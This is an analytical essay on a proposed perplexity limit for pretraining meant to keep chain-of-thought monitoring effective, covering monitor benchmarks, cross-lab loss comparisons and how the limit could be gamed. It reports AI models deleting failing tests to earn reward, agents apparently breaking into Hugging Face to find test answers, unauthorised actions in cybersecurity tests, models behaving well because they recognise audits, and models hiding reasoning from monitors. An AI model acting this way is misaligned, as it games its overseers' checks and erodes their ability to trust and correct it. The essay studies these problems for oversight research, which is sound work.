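The decline need not be permanent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. Bakker and Anwar measure this with mutual information, which is high if someone who has read the reasoning can predict the answer much better than someone who hasn't. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning they had first made less informative, and it also helped with unaltered models.

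That is encouraging, but the method makes models write more informative reasoning without making them need to. A model that can do 25 minutes of work without a chain of thought could still do so after this training. The authors have not tried the method on anything like Astra.

Monitors get better too. As AISI notes, developers typically use one frontier model to watch another, so a company that trains a smarter agent can soon have a smarter monitor. Monitoring can also improve without a new model. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that a weak monitor caught more in a stronger model's work when the monitor had more time to think, and that the gain was larger when it could read the chain of thought. Without that reasoning, even a very capable monitor has only the actions to go on, and some of those look harmless until it is too late.

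According to Barlark, Kaplan looks to white-box monitors, which examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. These monitors could in principle detect thinking that the model never writes down, and they are the most plausible route to the successor that Pachocki wants. But *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI does not yet use such techniques for this purpose, although it is investing more in alternatives, and that there is currently "no promising backup plan". The paper also says that reading the chain of thought will very likely be inadequate for its current role within a year.

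If the monitors and the models they check come from the same base model, a limit on perplexity would slow progress on both. Developers could still improve the monitors with more computing time, better post-training and access to activations. The limit is a bet that these improvements will continue while the models' unwritten reasoning grows more slowly.

### What would count as reaching the milestone

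Pachocki's example of a milestone is "the development of a successor to CoT monitors" (CoT means chain of thought). Taken literally, this would be easy to meet, because a company could develop a successor that doesn't work. A usable milestone would have to specify which kinds of misbehaviour a monitor must catch, in which models, how often, and with how many false alarms at most.

OpenAI has already built part of what this would need. Guan and colleagues designed three kinds of test:

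- **Intervention tests.** The tester changes something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- **Process tests.** The model solves a problem that has several possible solutions, and the monitor has to work out which approach it took.
- **Outcome-property tests.** The monitor has to tell whether the model's work has a certain property, for example whether it contains deliberate sabotage.

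The outcome-property tests suit a milestone best, because they would work just as well for a monitor that reads activations as for one that reads text. Guan's team scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of bad cases caught × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that always raises the alarm catches everything but clears nothing, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., April 2026) released most of the test data and the scoring code, so outsiders can run many of the tests themselves. A milestone would still need some secret test cases, because developers could tune a monitor to the public ones.

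A monitor can also have a high score and still be useless in practice. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and misbehave in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 95% of bad cases and clears 99% of harmless ones has a score of 0.94. It would catch nine or ten of the bad tasks each day, but it would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Even at the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the hypothetical agreement above, staff would have to go through 10,000 false alarms a day or leave that to another AI. The milestone should therefore set the two rates separately, taking into account how many alarms people can investigate.

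It is harder to know whether the test cases resemble real misbehaviour. Serious misbehaviour is rare, so testers have to plant it or set up situations likely to produce it. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated. A monitor may do well in tests and still miss what the same model does elsewhere.

The evidence that a new monitor works would also come only from models that have not crossed the limit, because developers have to reach the milestone before they cross it. They would have to extrapolate to the next model, and Pachocki says AI researchers have no satisfactory theory for this kind of extrapolation. This is a good argument for a series of limits close together. If each step is small, the next model will differ less from the ones on which the monitor worked, and developers can repeat the tests soon after crossing. The same problem also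 suggests that a milestone should include a second test after the limit has been lifted, with a promise to stop using the new model if the monitor fails.

Stein-Perlman doubts that any of this can work soon. He wrote in his comment that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way in the near future. This is one reason he prefers other forms of pacing, such as caps on computing power.

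He is asking for more than Pachocki's milestone requires. To lift the limit, developers would have to show that they would probably notice misbehaviour in time to stop it, which is easier than showing that a model is safe. A monitor that reads activations and reliably detects planted sabotage might provide that evidence within a year or two, though nobody has a strong basis for predicting the date.

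But Stein-Perlman's doubt raises a serious problem for the whole agreement. If the milestone is demanding, developers could be stuck at the first limit for years. They could get past it by accepting a weaker milestone, which would become more tempting the longer they waited. Developers who mean to keep the promise should therefore write down the test for the milestone before any of them reaches the limit.

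## What a limit on pretraining leaves out

Developers waiting at a perplexity limit could keep improving their existing models. They could give a base model more reinforcement learning, teach it to use better tools or let it reason for longer before it answers, none of which would change its perplexity. Mowshowitz lists this first among the measure's problems and writes that perplexity is "missing at least half the picture". If researchers took two years to reach the milestone, companies could keep releasing better models throughout that time.

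### The comparisons in Anthropic's reply

Kaplan makes the same objection and supports it with figures for older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows these figures as reported by 机器之心, with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column applies a hypothetical rule that no developer may go below 0.88.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI | With a limit of 0.88 |
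|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | stopped |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | different test |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | different test |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | different test |

Anthropic tests its models on its own code, so the Claude losses are comparable only with one another.

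If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.88 at the start of 2025, OpenAI would have had to give up GPT-4.5, which it released that February. It could still have released o3 in April, although o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 AECI points higher than GPT-4o. If five AECI points correspond to a doubling in task length, as five points on Epoch's own index once roughly did, o3 could handle tasks about 20 times as long as GPT-4o.

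The biggest jumps in the table come from o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first OpenAI and Claude models that could reason at length before answering. The score rose by only about three points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which both lacked this ability. A developer can introduce long reasoning only once, so the table probably exaggerates how much a company could gain today without improving its base model.

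The gains have continued, though, long after the switch to reasoning. Between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248, while the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 174.6.

Kaplan's comparison is a little unfair to Pachocki because it treats GPT-4.5 as a finished product, when developers can also train a base model further. OpenAI never sold a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's reasoning training. Such a model would probably have scored above 149, and a limit of 0.88 would have prevented it. A perplexity limit can therefore reduce how capable a developer's best possible model is at a given time, even though it allows some strong models and blocks some weaker ones.

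The table is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki has not proposed that.

### How much progress comes after pretraining

A few pairs of models can't show how much a limit would slow progress overall. That depends on what share of the gains comes from pretraining.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the ECI began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task models can complete began to grow 40% faster that October. Epoch AI observes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and developers' growing focus on reinforcement learning. As a rough estimate, if reinforcement learning caused the whole change, it accounts for nearly half of the growth in the best ECI score since then.

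In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong. Only OpenAI's scores had sped up in 2024. OpenAI overtook its rivals, so for a while its trend and the industry's were almost the same. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

nostalgebraist suspects that both companies had the same speed-up at different times, as each started using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. This competes with METR's view that AI help with research probably explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's base models also improved faster in 2026, so pretraining could explain part of it as well.

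The timing alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A better method is to compare models from different dates that have the same perplexity.

### A study of open-weight models

Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether did this in the study he published on 30 November. He took every open-weight reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the machine he used. This left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

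He measured the log-perplexity of each base model and adjusted it so that differences between tokenizers would not matter. Then he fitted a formula of this kind to the data:

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

A program chose a, b and c to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Here c is how much the score rises per year among models with the same log-perplexity. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. So for a model released in January 2026, the formula would predict a score 6.9 points higher than for one released in January 2025 whose base model predicted text equally well.

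Perplexity and release date together account for 90% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90). Much of that variation probably comes from model size, since the largest model had over a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, so the high R² is weaker support for the estimate of c than it may appear. The interval around 6.9 is a better guide to how precise the result is.

Ivanov also needed to know how fast the best open-weight models were improving without any limit. Epoch AI had found a trend of 16.6 points a year for the whole frontier, and he used the same method to get 13.3 points a year for open-weight reasoning models. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%, so about half of these models' progress would have happened even if base models had stopped getting better at predicting text.

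#### Why a limit could at most halve progress

If this result held for frontier companies, their finished models would keep improving at 52% of the current speed after they reached a perplexity limit. The next table shows the effect, assuming that models would gain 13.3 points a year without the limit.

| Share of progress that continues | Time to make a normal year's progress | Gain during two years at the limit |
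|---|---|---|
| 100% (no limit) | 12 months | 27 points |
| 75% | 16 months | 20 points |
| 52% | 23 months | 14 points |
| 35% | 34 months | 9 points |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale of the ECI, are 20 points apart. Developers could therefore improve their models by about half of that gap, or as much as all of it, during a two-year wait. A monitor that worked at the start of the wait would have to work on quite different models by the end, which is a difficulty for a proposal meant to give monitoring time to catch up.

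Ivanov writes "at most" because the 52% comes from a period when developers were also free to work on pretraining. Once a limit stopped that work, they could move researchers and computing power to post-training, and progress there might speed up. A limit would also have no effect on a company that had not yet reached it.

He doesn't think this rules the idea out. He argues that halving the speed of progress is better than doing nothing, and may even be the right amount to slow it.

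#### The checks on the data

Ivanov measured perplexity on nine datasets, grouped into three mixtures of three: web text, code and miscellaneous data of the sort developers use in pretraining. All the data was newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorised it. Models that did well on one mixture usually did well on the others, and the choice of mixture hardly changed the 52%.

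This partly answers Toby Ord, who objected that OpenAI measures perplexity only on code, and that recent models get more training on code. But individual datasets agreed less well than the mixtures, and OpenAI's small sample of its own codebase is more like one of Ivanov's individual datasets than a mixture.

Other reasonable changes to the method made little difference. Using only one developer's models could move the estimate further, but 52% stayed within the margin of error each time. Those margins must have been wide, because each group had so few models.

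One remaining weakness is that the division combines a figure for typical reasoning models of all sizes (6.9) with a figure for the record holders only (13.3). If post-training helps the strongest models by a different amount than it helps small ones, the share for the frontier will be different.

### Whether the result would carry over

Ivanov says he doesn't know how likely the trend is to hold for closed models, especially if developers agree to a limit and can then only improve post-training and increase the amount of reasoning.

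Open-weight developers can train their models on answers written by stronger closed models, and so pick up abilities that a frontier company had to develop itself. If all frontier companies slowed down, there would be fewer new abilities to copy, so 52% could be too high for a world with a shared limit.

OpenAI's ECI score rose by about nine points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2, while log-perplexity hardly changed. Estimates of the whole frontier's rate of progress since reasoning models arrived range from about 14 points a year to the 16.6 that Ivanov cites. By this rough comparison, OpenAI progressed at 54% to 64% of the frontier's rate with almost no help from a better base model.

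This is the closest thing to a test of a perplexity limit at a frontier company, and the result is close to Ivanov's. It is limited evidence, because ECI scores are uncertain by a few points, and an error of three points in the nine would change the share by about 20 percentage points. OpenAI was also still learning how to train reasoning models that year, and the easiest improvements may already have been made.

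#### How much reinforcement learning can teach

There is a theoretical reason to expect progress from a fixed base model to slow down or become narrower. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning give a model to learn from.

Late in pretraining, each token still gives the model about three bits of information it had not predicted. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a grader marks its answer right or wrong. That mark gives the model at most one bit, and less if the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Pretraining on the same number of tokens could supply about 30,000 bits. For a task that needs a million tokens, pretraining could supply about three million times as much information as the mark.

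These numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are much more useful than others. Learning whether a program works is usually more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. A grader can also give partial marks. The essay makes these points and acknowledges that reinforcement learning has worked very well in mathematics and programming.

According to the essay, this is because reinforcement learning produces depth without much breadth. DeepMind trained a system that played Go better than any human but could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically had in mind, which is why developers kept finding unexpected abilities in early GPT models. The essay predicted fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning.

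If that is right, Ivanov's 52% understates how much a perplexity limit would do against the danger that worries Pachocki most, which is abilities that nobody is testing for. The ECI can't show this effect because it consists of existing benchmarks, and developers can aim their reinforcement learning at the skills those benchmarks measure.

The limit would do much less to restrict abilities that developers want. Companies would train the most valuable skills, and AI research is one of them. Kaplan regards recursive self-improvement without human oversight as the thing the industry must avoid. A company at the limit could still work towards it by rewarding an existing model for good research.

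### The push towards heavier reinforcement learning

Besides the objection that a perplexity limit would do too little, Kaplan claims that it could do harm, because it would change how developers build their models.

A company at the limit would have to improve its product by some means other than more pretraining. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan expects companies to take smaller and cheaper base models and put them through extremely intensive reinforcement learning. Lorica sees the same incentive. Companies could respond this way without bad faith, since reinforcement learning would become the best use of their computing power.

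Kaplan thinks this route is riskier because reinforcement learning depends on thousands of separate reward schemes, and any of them can be wrong. Developers train models in environments, each with a task, tools and a grader. For example, a model might have to repair a program and earn a reward when all the tests pass. If it can edit the tests, it can earn the reward by deleting the ones that fail. Training then makes this behaviour more likely, and the model may learn more generally to do whatever raises the score.

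Anthropic uses thousands of these environments. If a company had 5,000 and 1% had mistakes, its models would train on 50 faulty ones. The harder it trained them, the more reliably they would find and exploit the mistakes. Pretraining has its own problems, but its goal is the same everywhere, and a model can't improve its score by tampering with the text it has to predict.

#### Evidence from recent incidents

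According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan has evidence that faulty environments helped cause some recent incidents. Anthropic had described the underlying behaviour in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced unauthorised actions by the company's models during cybersecurity tests to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

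Both problems are what one would expect from training that rewards finishing the task regardless of how the model does it. OpenAI's agents also fit this pattern, since they seem to have broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. These incidents support the idea that bad reward schemes are dangerous. But all these models had a strong base as well as a lot of reinforcement learning, so the incidents can't show whether a model with a weaker base and even more reinforcement learning would have behaved worse.

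Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training set-ups. One prediction is that more varied training with the same amount of compute favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

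Skill at repairing programs helps a model only in environments about programs, while working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly every environment. A company that could no longer improve its base models would probably add many new environments to cover more skills, and on this account that would also encourage its models to seek reward. But the prediction is about the variety of the training, so it supports only part of Kaplan's claim.

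#### The audit scores

Kaplan's most direct evidence that stronger base models are safer comes from four Claude models that went through post-training in the same round. Anthropic gave each of them an automated alignment audit, which scores how much a model misbehaves. Lower is better. 机器之心 lists the results, here from the smallest model to the largest:

| Model | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
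| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores fall with each step up in size and strength, by 16% in total. Kaplan says Anthropic has seen the same thing over several generations of Claude: when the base model is better, the finished model is better at applying its alignment training to situations the training did not cover. This is plausible, because a model that understands more should be better at grasping what its developers meant by their examples.

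He also mentions that Fable 5.2 was the model most aware of being evaluated. It may have behaved well because it recognised the audit, which is a serious problem for the scores.

A small effect of this kind would be enough to produce the whole difference. For example, two models might both misbehave in 10% of the situations they believe to be real, and never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 20% of the audit's scenarios as tests and the second recognises 33%, they will misbehave in 8% and 6.7% of the audit respectively. The second model's audit rate is 16% lower, even though both models are equally dangerous outside the audit.

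There are also only four models. If the size of the base model made no difference, the scores would still come out in this order about one time in 24.

Even if the scores are accurate, they compare stronger base models with weaker ones after similar post-training. A perplexity limit would lead developers to combine a weaker base model with much more reinforcement learning, and none of the four models was trained that way. According to oaoage, Kaplan himself calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and writes that there is no solid science of alignment yet.

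### Better behaviour against easier monitoring

The argument for limiting pretraining is that stronger base models are harder to monitor, because they can do more thinking without writing it down. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's evidence for this and adds some from his own company. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling its chain of thought when someone asks it to, 机器之心 reports. But better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring, and he concludes that limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be the greater risk.

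The disagreement is over whether it is better to have a model that misbehaves more often but is easier to catch, or one that misbehaves less often but hides it better. Neither is safer in general. In a made-up example, two models are equally capable. The one with the weaker base misbehaves in 20 of every million tasks, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 95% of these cases, so it misses one. The one with the stronger base misbehaves in 10, but the monitor catches 80%, so it misses two. If the monitor caught 92% of those 10 cases, it would miss fewer than one on average, and the model with the stronger base would be safer.

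Nobody has published both rates for a pair of models like this. Each side has mostly measured the part of the problem that supports its view. Kaplan has evidence about how often models misbehave, and OpenAI has evidence about how easily monitors can follow them.

OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought lends some unexpected support to Kaplan's argument. A company that relied on much heavier reinforcement learning could therefore produce a model that seeks reward and can also hide its reasons. Such a model might still need to write out long calculations because its base is weaker, but a monitor could no longer rely on its chain of thought for an honest account of its aims.

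Either company could test this without waiting for an agreement. It could take two small base models, one clearly better at predicting text, and train the weaker one with more reinforcement learning until both finished models scored the same on a capability index. Then it could count how often each model misbehaved in situations the model believed were real, and how many of those cases a monitor caught. If the model with the weaker base did worse on the two measures together, a limit on perplexity would be unsafe without a limit on reinforcement learning.

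## Why the laboratories' figures cannot be compared directly

A limit that binds several companies has to be equally strict for each of them, and nobody can check that with the losses published so far. The companies test on different text and most likely use different units, which is why their losses are so far apart. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a log-perplexity of 0.761, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a pretraining loss of 0.237, which makes it look much better at predicting text. The finished models are close, with AECI scores of 176.4 for Astra and 179.4 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. Even that small lead is doubtful because Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 with its best internal settings and Astra with the public ones.

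### Loss per token and loss per byte

The tokenizer determines how many predictions a model makes. In the earlier example, the model gave "pine" a probability of 0.2 and "forest" a probability of 0.6. If a tokenizer treats "pine forest" as one token, an equally good model should give that token a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The values of −ln p add up to 2.12 either way, but the average per token is 1.06 with two tokens and 2.12 with one.

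The same thing happens over a whole text. Suppose two equally good models read 1,000 bytes of code (one byte stores one ordinary English character), and each has a total loss of 225 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

| Tokens in the text | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.225 |

The difference between 0.90 and 0.75 is slightly larger than OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-5.2 to Astra, and here it comes entirely from the way the tokenizers cut the text. The remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

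loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

Models of identical capacity can have very different losses per token if their vocabularies differ. O'Shei (2026) raises this objection in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, but dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens removes most of the problem.

Without this adjustment, Anthropic would reach a limit first because its tokenizer splits the same text into more tokens, as Davidmanheim complained. *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* suggests how large the effect is. Playcode, which sells an AI website builder, ran one file of 2,888 characters through several companies' tokenizers. The last column below shows the limit on each of the other tokenizers that would be as strict as 0.70 on OpenAI's.

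| Tokenizer | Tokens in the file | Equivalent limit per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.x | 681 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 718 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 788 | 0.60 |
| Claude, older | 898 | 0.53 |
| Claude, newest | 1,178 | 0.40 |

If developers applied the 0.70 limit to everyone without adjusting it, Anthropic would have to stop at a base model that scores about 1.21 per OpenAI token on this file. GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 on OpenAI's test, so the limit would hold Anthropic to roughly the technology of 2022 or earlier. One file can't give an exact conversion, and the gap is smaller for English prose, where Anthropic's tokenizer produces about 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenAI's, but an unadjusted limit would still be unreasonable.

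The OpenAI employees who answered Davidmanheim were right that the adjustment is easy, since it takes only two counts and a division. OpenAI could also publish its own series per byte, which would remove any distortion from its 2024 change of tokenizer.

Even when testers divide the loss by bytes, they have to give every model the same amount of preceding text, because models predict better with more of it. A window of 8,000 tokens would hold about 34,000 bytes of Playcode's file with OpenAI's tokenizer but about 20,000 with Claude's newest, so testers should set the window in bytes. The standard calculation also ignores the probability a model gives to unusual combinations of tokens that spell the same text, which makes the loss slightly too high, usually by a negligible amount.

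### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in response to OpenAI's, and put the two on separate charts. These are the values and dates that 机器之心 gives:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
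| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The November model is the most capable one that Anthropic uses internally. It scores 186.3 on the AECI, about seven points above Fable 5.2.

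The test data is Anthropic's own code, according to oaoage. The unit is less certain, since *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports only that each company uses its own unit.

Anthropic's loss figures seem to be adjusted for the tokenizer, most likely by dividing by bytes or characters. They are very probably not plain loss per token. Claude's newest tokenizer split Playcode's file into 31% more tokens than the older one did. If Anthropic's figures were per token and its test code behaved similarly, switching tokenizers would by itself have lowered the loss by about 24%. The largest drop between neighbouring models in the series, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, is 10%.

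It remains unclear whether Anthropic counts in nats or in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). On code like Playcode's file, Astra's 0.761 per token would be 0.18 nats or 0.26 bits per byte. Fable 5.2's 0.237 is believable in either unit. If it is in nats, Astra's loss is about a quarter lower than Fable 5.2's. If it is in bits, Fable 5.2's loss is about 8% lower than Astra's. Neither result would show which model predicts better, because the two companies' code may not be equally predictable. A codebase full of repetitive configuration files gives every model a lower loss than one full of unusual algorithms.

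### What the two curves can show

oaoage reports that only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Even that is a little too generous. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.156 a year in 2026 according to METR's fit, and Anthropic's fell by about 0.03 a year between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, but the slopes depend on the units just as the heights do.

Reporting each improvement as a percentage reduction in loss would remove the difference in units, but not the effect of the entropy floor. Suppose a new model halves the gap between its loss and the floor on two tests. On the first, the floor is 0.10 and the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.15, a reduction of 25%. On the second, the floor is 0.20 and the loss falls from 0.30 to 0.25, a reduction of only 17%, even though the improvement is the same.

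The change in slope within each curve is a better basis for comparison. Let x be a model's loss on OpenAI's test and y its loss on Anthropic's, and suppose that the two are related by a straight line:

y = a + b × x

Here b accounts for the difference in units and a for a difference in floors. Every slope on Anthropic's test is then b times the corresponding slope on OpenAI's, so if progress becomes seven times as fast on one test, it becomes seven times as fast on the other, whatever a and b are.

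By this standard, the fall in loss has sped up more at OpenAI than at Anthropic. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before in early 2026. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and by 0.031 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. The last of these rates is less than twice the first. The three internal models improved faster, at 0.052 a year, or about three times the early rate, but they span only three months.

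Anthropic's base models therefore seem to have improved more steadily, while OpenAI's did not improve for a long time and then improved quickly. The straight-line relation is only an approximation, and it would fail if one company had suddenly added much more code to its training data.

Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if the numbers are not comparable between companies at first, because the trend within one family of models matters most. He is right about tracking progress, but a common limit requires comparable numbers. Without them, each company could promise to stop at some point on its own curve, but its rivals couldn't tell whether it had chosen a point it would not reach for years.

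OpenAI and Anthropic could make their existing curves roughly comparable without showing each other any code. Each would run the same ten open-weight models on its private test and publish the scores, which anyone could then use to estimate a and b. This would correct for differences in units and in how predictable the code is, but not for the advantage a company's models have on its own test if they trained on other parts of its codebase. The strongest open-weight models are also weaker than the models near a limit, so the line would have to be extrapolated beyond the data.

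### A common test set

For a binding limit, all the companies would have to test on the same text. None of them should supply it, because the supplier's own model would have an advantage and because the companies want to keep their code private. An outside body such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute would be better suited to write it.

The design has a precedent in Paloma, a benchmark that measures perplexity separately in 546 domains of English and code, including the 100 largest communities on Reddit and a range of programming languages. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, built it this way to avoid assuming that a model's perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others. Developers could reuse this design for a limit but not the texts, which have been public for three years and may have ended up in training data.

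#### Keeping the text out of training data

The simplest way to avoid testing models on text they were trained on is to use text written after their training, as Ivanov did. Each new generation of models needs new test text, since text published in January may be in training data by June.

Another problem with new text is that language models write a lot of it, which was not true in 2019. A Claude model will probably predict text by another Claude model better than text by GPT, so a test set full of Claude's code would bring Anthropic closer to the limit. The test set could instead combine new writing commissioned from people who work without AI with licensed private code written before coding agents became common. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would cost $750,000 at a dollar a word. That is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

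Copyright is another obstacle. Ivanov published his code but not the text he collected, and warns that rerunning his collection scripts may not produce identical data. A limit needs identical data, so its author would have to own the text or have a licence for it.

The text would also have to stay secret from the people who train the models. According to 机器之心, both OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit embedded evaluators. These evaluators could bring in the text, test a finished base model on it and delete it afterwards, though this might not stop a company from distorting its score on purpose.

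Even if everyone is careful, the author will occasionally have to replace the text, and the limit will have to carry over to the new one. Examiners handle this by giving some pupils both the old and new exams, and testers can likewise run old models on both texts. Suppose two old models score 0.200 and 0.180 per byte on the original text, and 0.220 and 0.195 on the replacement. A fall of 0.025 on the replacement then corresponds to a fall of 0.020 on the original, so a new model that scores 0.1825 on the replacement would have scored about 0.170 on the original. Developers would have to keep their old base models for this.

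#### Code, web text or a mixture

Ivanov's results favour a mixture, since his three mixtures agreed with one another more closely than single datasets did. But his models differed greatly in size, and a model a hundred times as large will be better at predicting almost everything. Frontier models are much closer to each other, so the choice of text could easily change their order.

The weights in the mixture matter for the same reason. In this made-up example, Company X has concentrated on code and Company Y on prose:

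| | Code | Prose | Average with half code | Average with one-fifth code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.315 | 0.402 |
| Company Y | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.320 | 0.398 |

If code counts for half of the test, X has the lower loss and would reach a limit first, but if code counts for one-fifth, Y would. Each company has a reason to argue for the weights that suit it, so they should agree on the weights before anyone runs the test. The choice of languages raises the same problem. A Chinese developer's model would look weaker than it is on an all-English test, and the limit would be too lenient for it.

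Using a mixture of many small parts and publishing a score for each would at least show when a company's low average comes from one specialty.

#### New kinds of models

A common test has to work for models unlike today's. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I* describes H-Nets, which have no fixed tokenizer and instead read raw bytes and learn how to group them. Cartesia, which makes speech software, reports that an H-Net matched an open-source transformer with 3 billion parameters while using a tenth of the compute and data. If testers counted every byte as a token, an H-Net with a loss of 0.225 would seem far past a limit of 0.70, though it might predict no better than the two models with 225 nats in the first table. Measuring loss per byte for all three models would avoid this error.

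Looped transformers, reportedly including Astra, are harder to compare because some can vary how many times they run through their layers, and these usually predict better with more passes. The test rules would have to fix the number of passes, preferably at the number that gives the model its lowest loss, since the limit concerns what the model can do.

Text diffusion models are the hardest to compare. They work on many positions at once and gradually turn noise or blanks into text, so they don't assign a probability to each next token in turn. Testers can usually calculate only an upper bound on such a model's loss. If the limit were 0.17 per byte, a diffusion model with a bound of 0.18 might have a true loss of 0.16, and testers could not tell that it had crossed the limit.

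## Whether a perplexity limit could be gamed or verified

Even a common test on secret text measures only the model that a company hands over, and a company facing a limit would want that model to score badly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Loss works well as a research tool because researchers who distort it mislead only themselves, but under a limit, a high loss would let a company keep training.

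A perplexity limit rewards a bad score, which is easier to fake than the good scores people usually have in mind when they invoke Goodhart's law. A model can't predict a lot of new text well by luck, but a high loss may come from a weak model or from a strong one that does badly on this test, just as someone who knows Greek can still fail a Greek exam. Kaplan's remark, which Faisal quotes, also applies here: loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one.

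### How a developer could worsen its score

机器之心 lists the methods Kaplan has in mind, all of which can raise the loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning.

One way to game a perplexity limit involves the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers normally shrink it towards the end of pretraining, and the loss then drops further. A company could test its base model before this happens and shrink the learning rate in the next stage of training. Kaplan also expects that companies under a limit might move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. A limit therefore needs to define where pretraining ends or apply to the lowest loss the model reaches at any stage.

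Developers can also add other goals to pretraining, such as predicting several tokens ahead, or switch to text diffusion, which makes the true loss hard to calculate. They can also format their training data differently from the test text.

A made-up example shows how little the last method might harm a model. Suppose a company's base model would score 0.69, and the limit is 0.70. During pretraining, the company inserts a meaningless marker token at 4% of positions, chosen at random. The model learns to give the marker a probability of about 4% everywhere, which multiplies the probability of every real token by 0.96. The test text contains no markers, so the loss rises by −ln 0.96, or about 0.04, to 0.73. The model still ranks the real tokens in the same order, and a little more training on clean text would undo the change. Keeping the test text secret doesn't help, because the trick works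 on any text.

Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. If the test text contains even one Z, the model has assigned it a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, the model's perplexity is also infinite, though the model may be extremely capable. Testers could easily spot this and could cap the penalty for any one token, but a cap would not help against the marker, which adds a small amount to every token's penalty.

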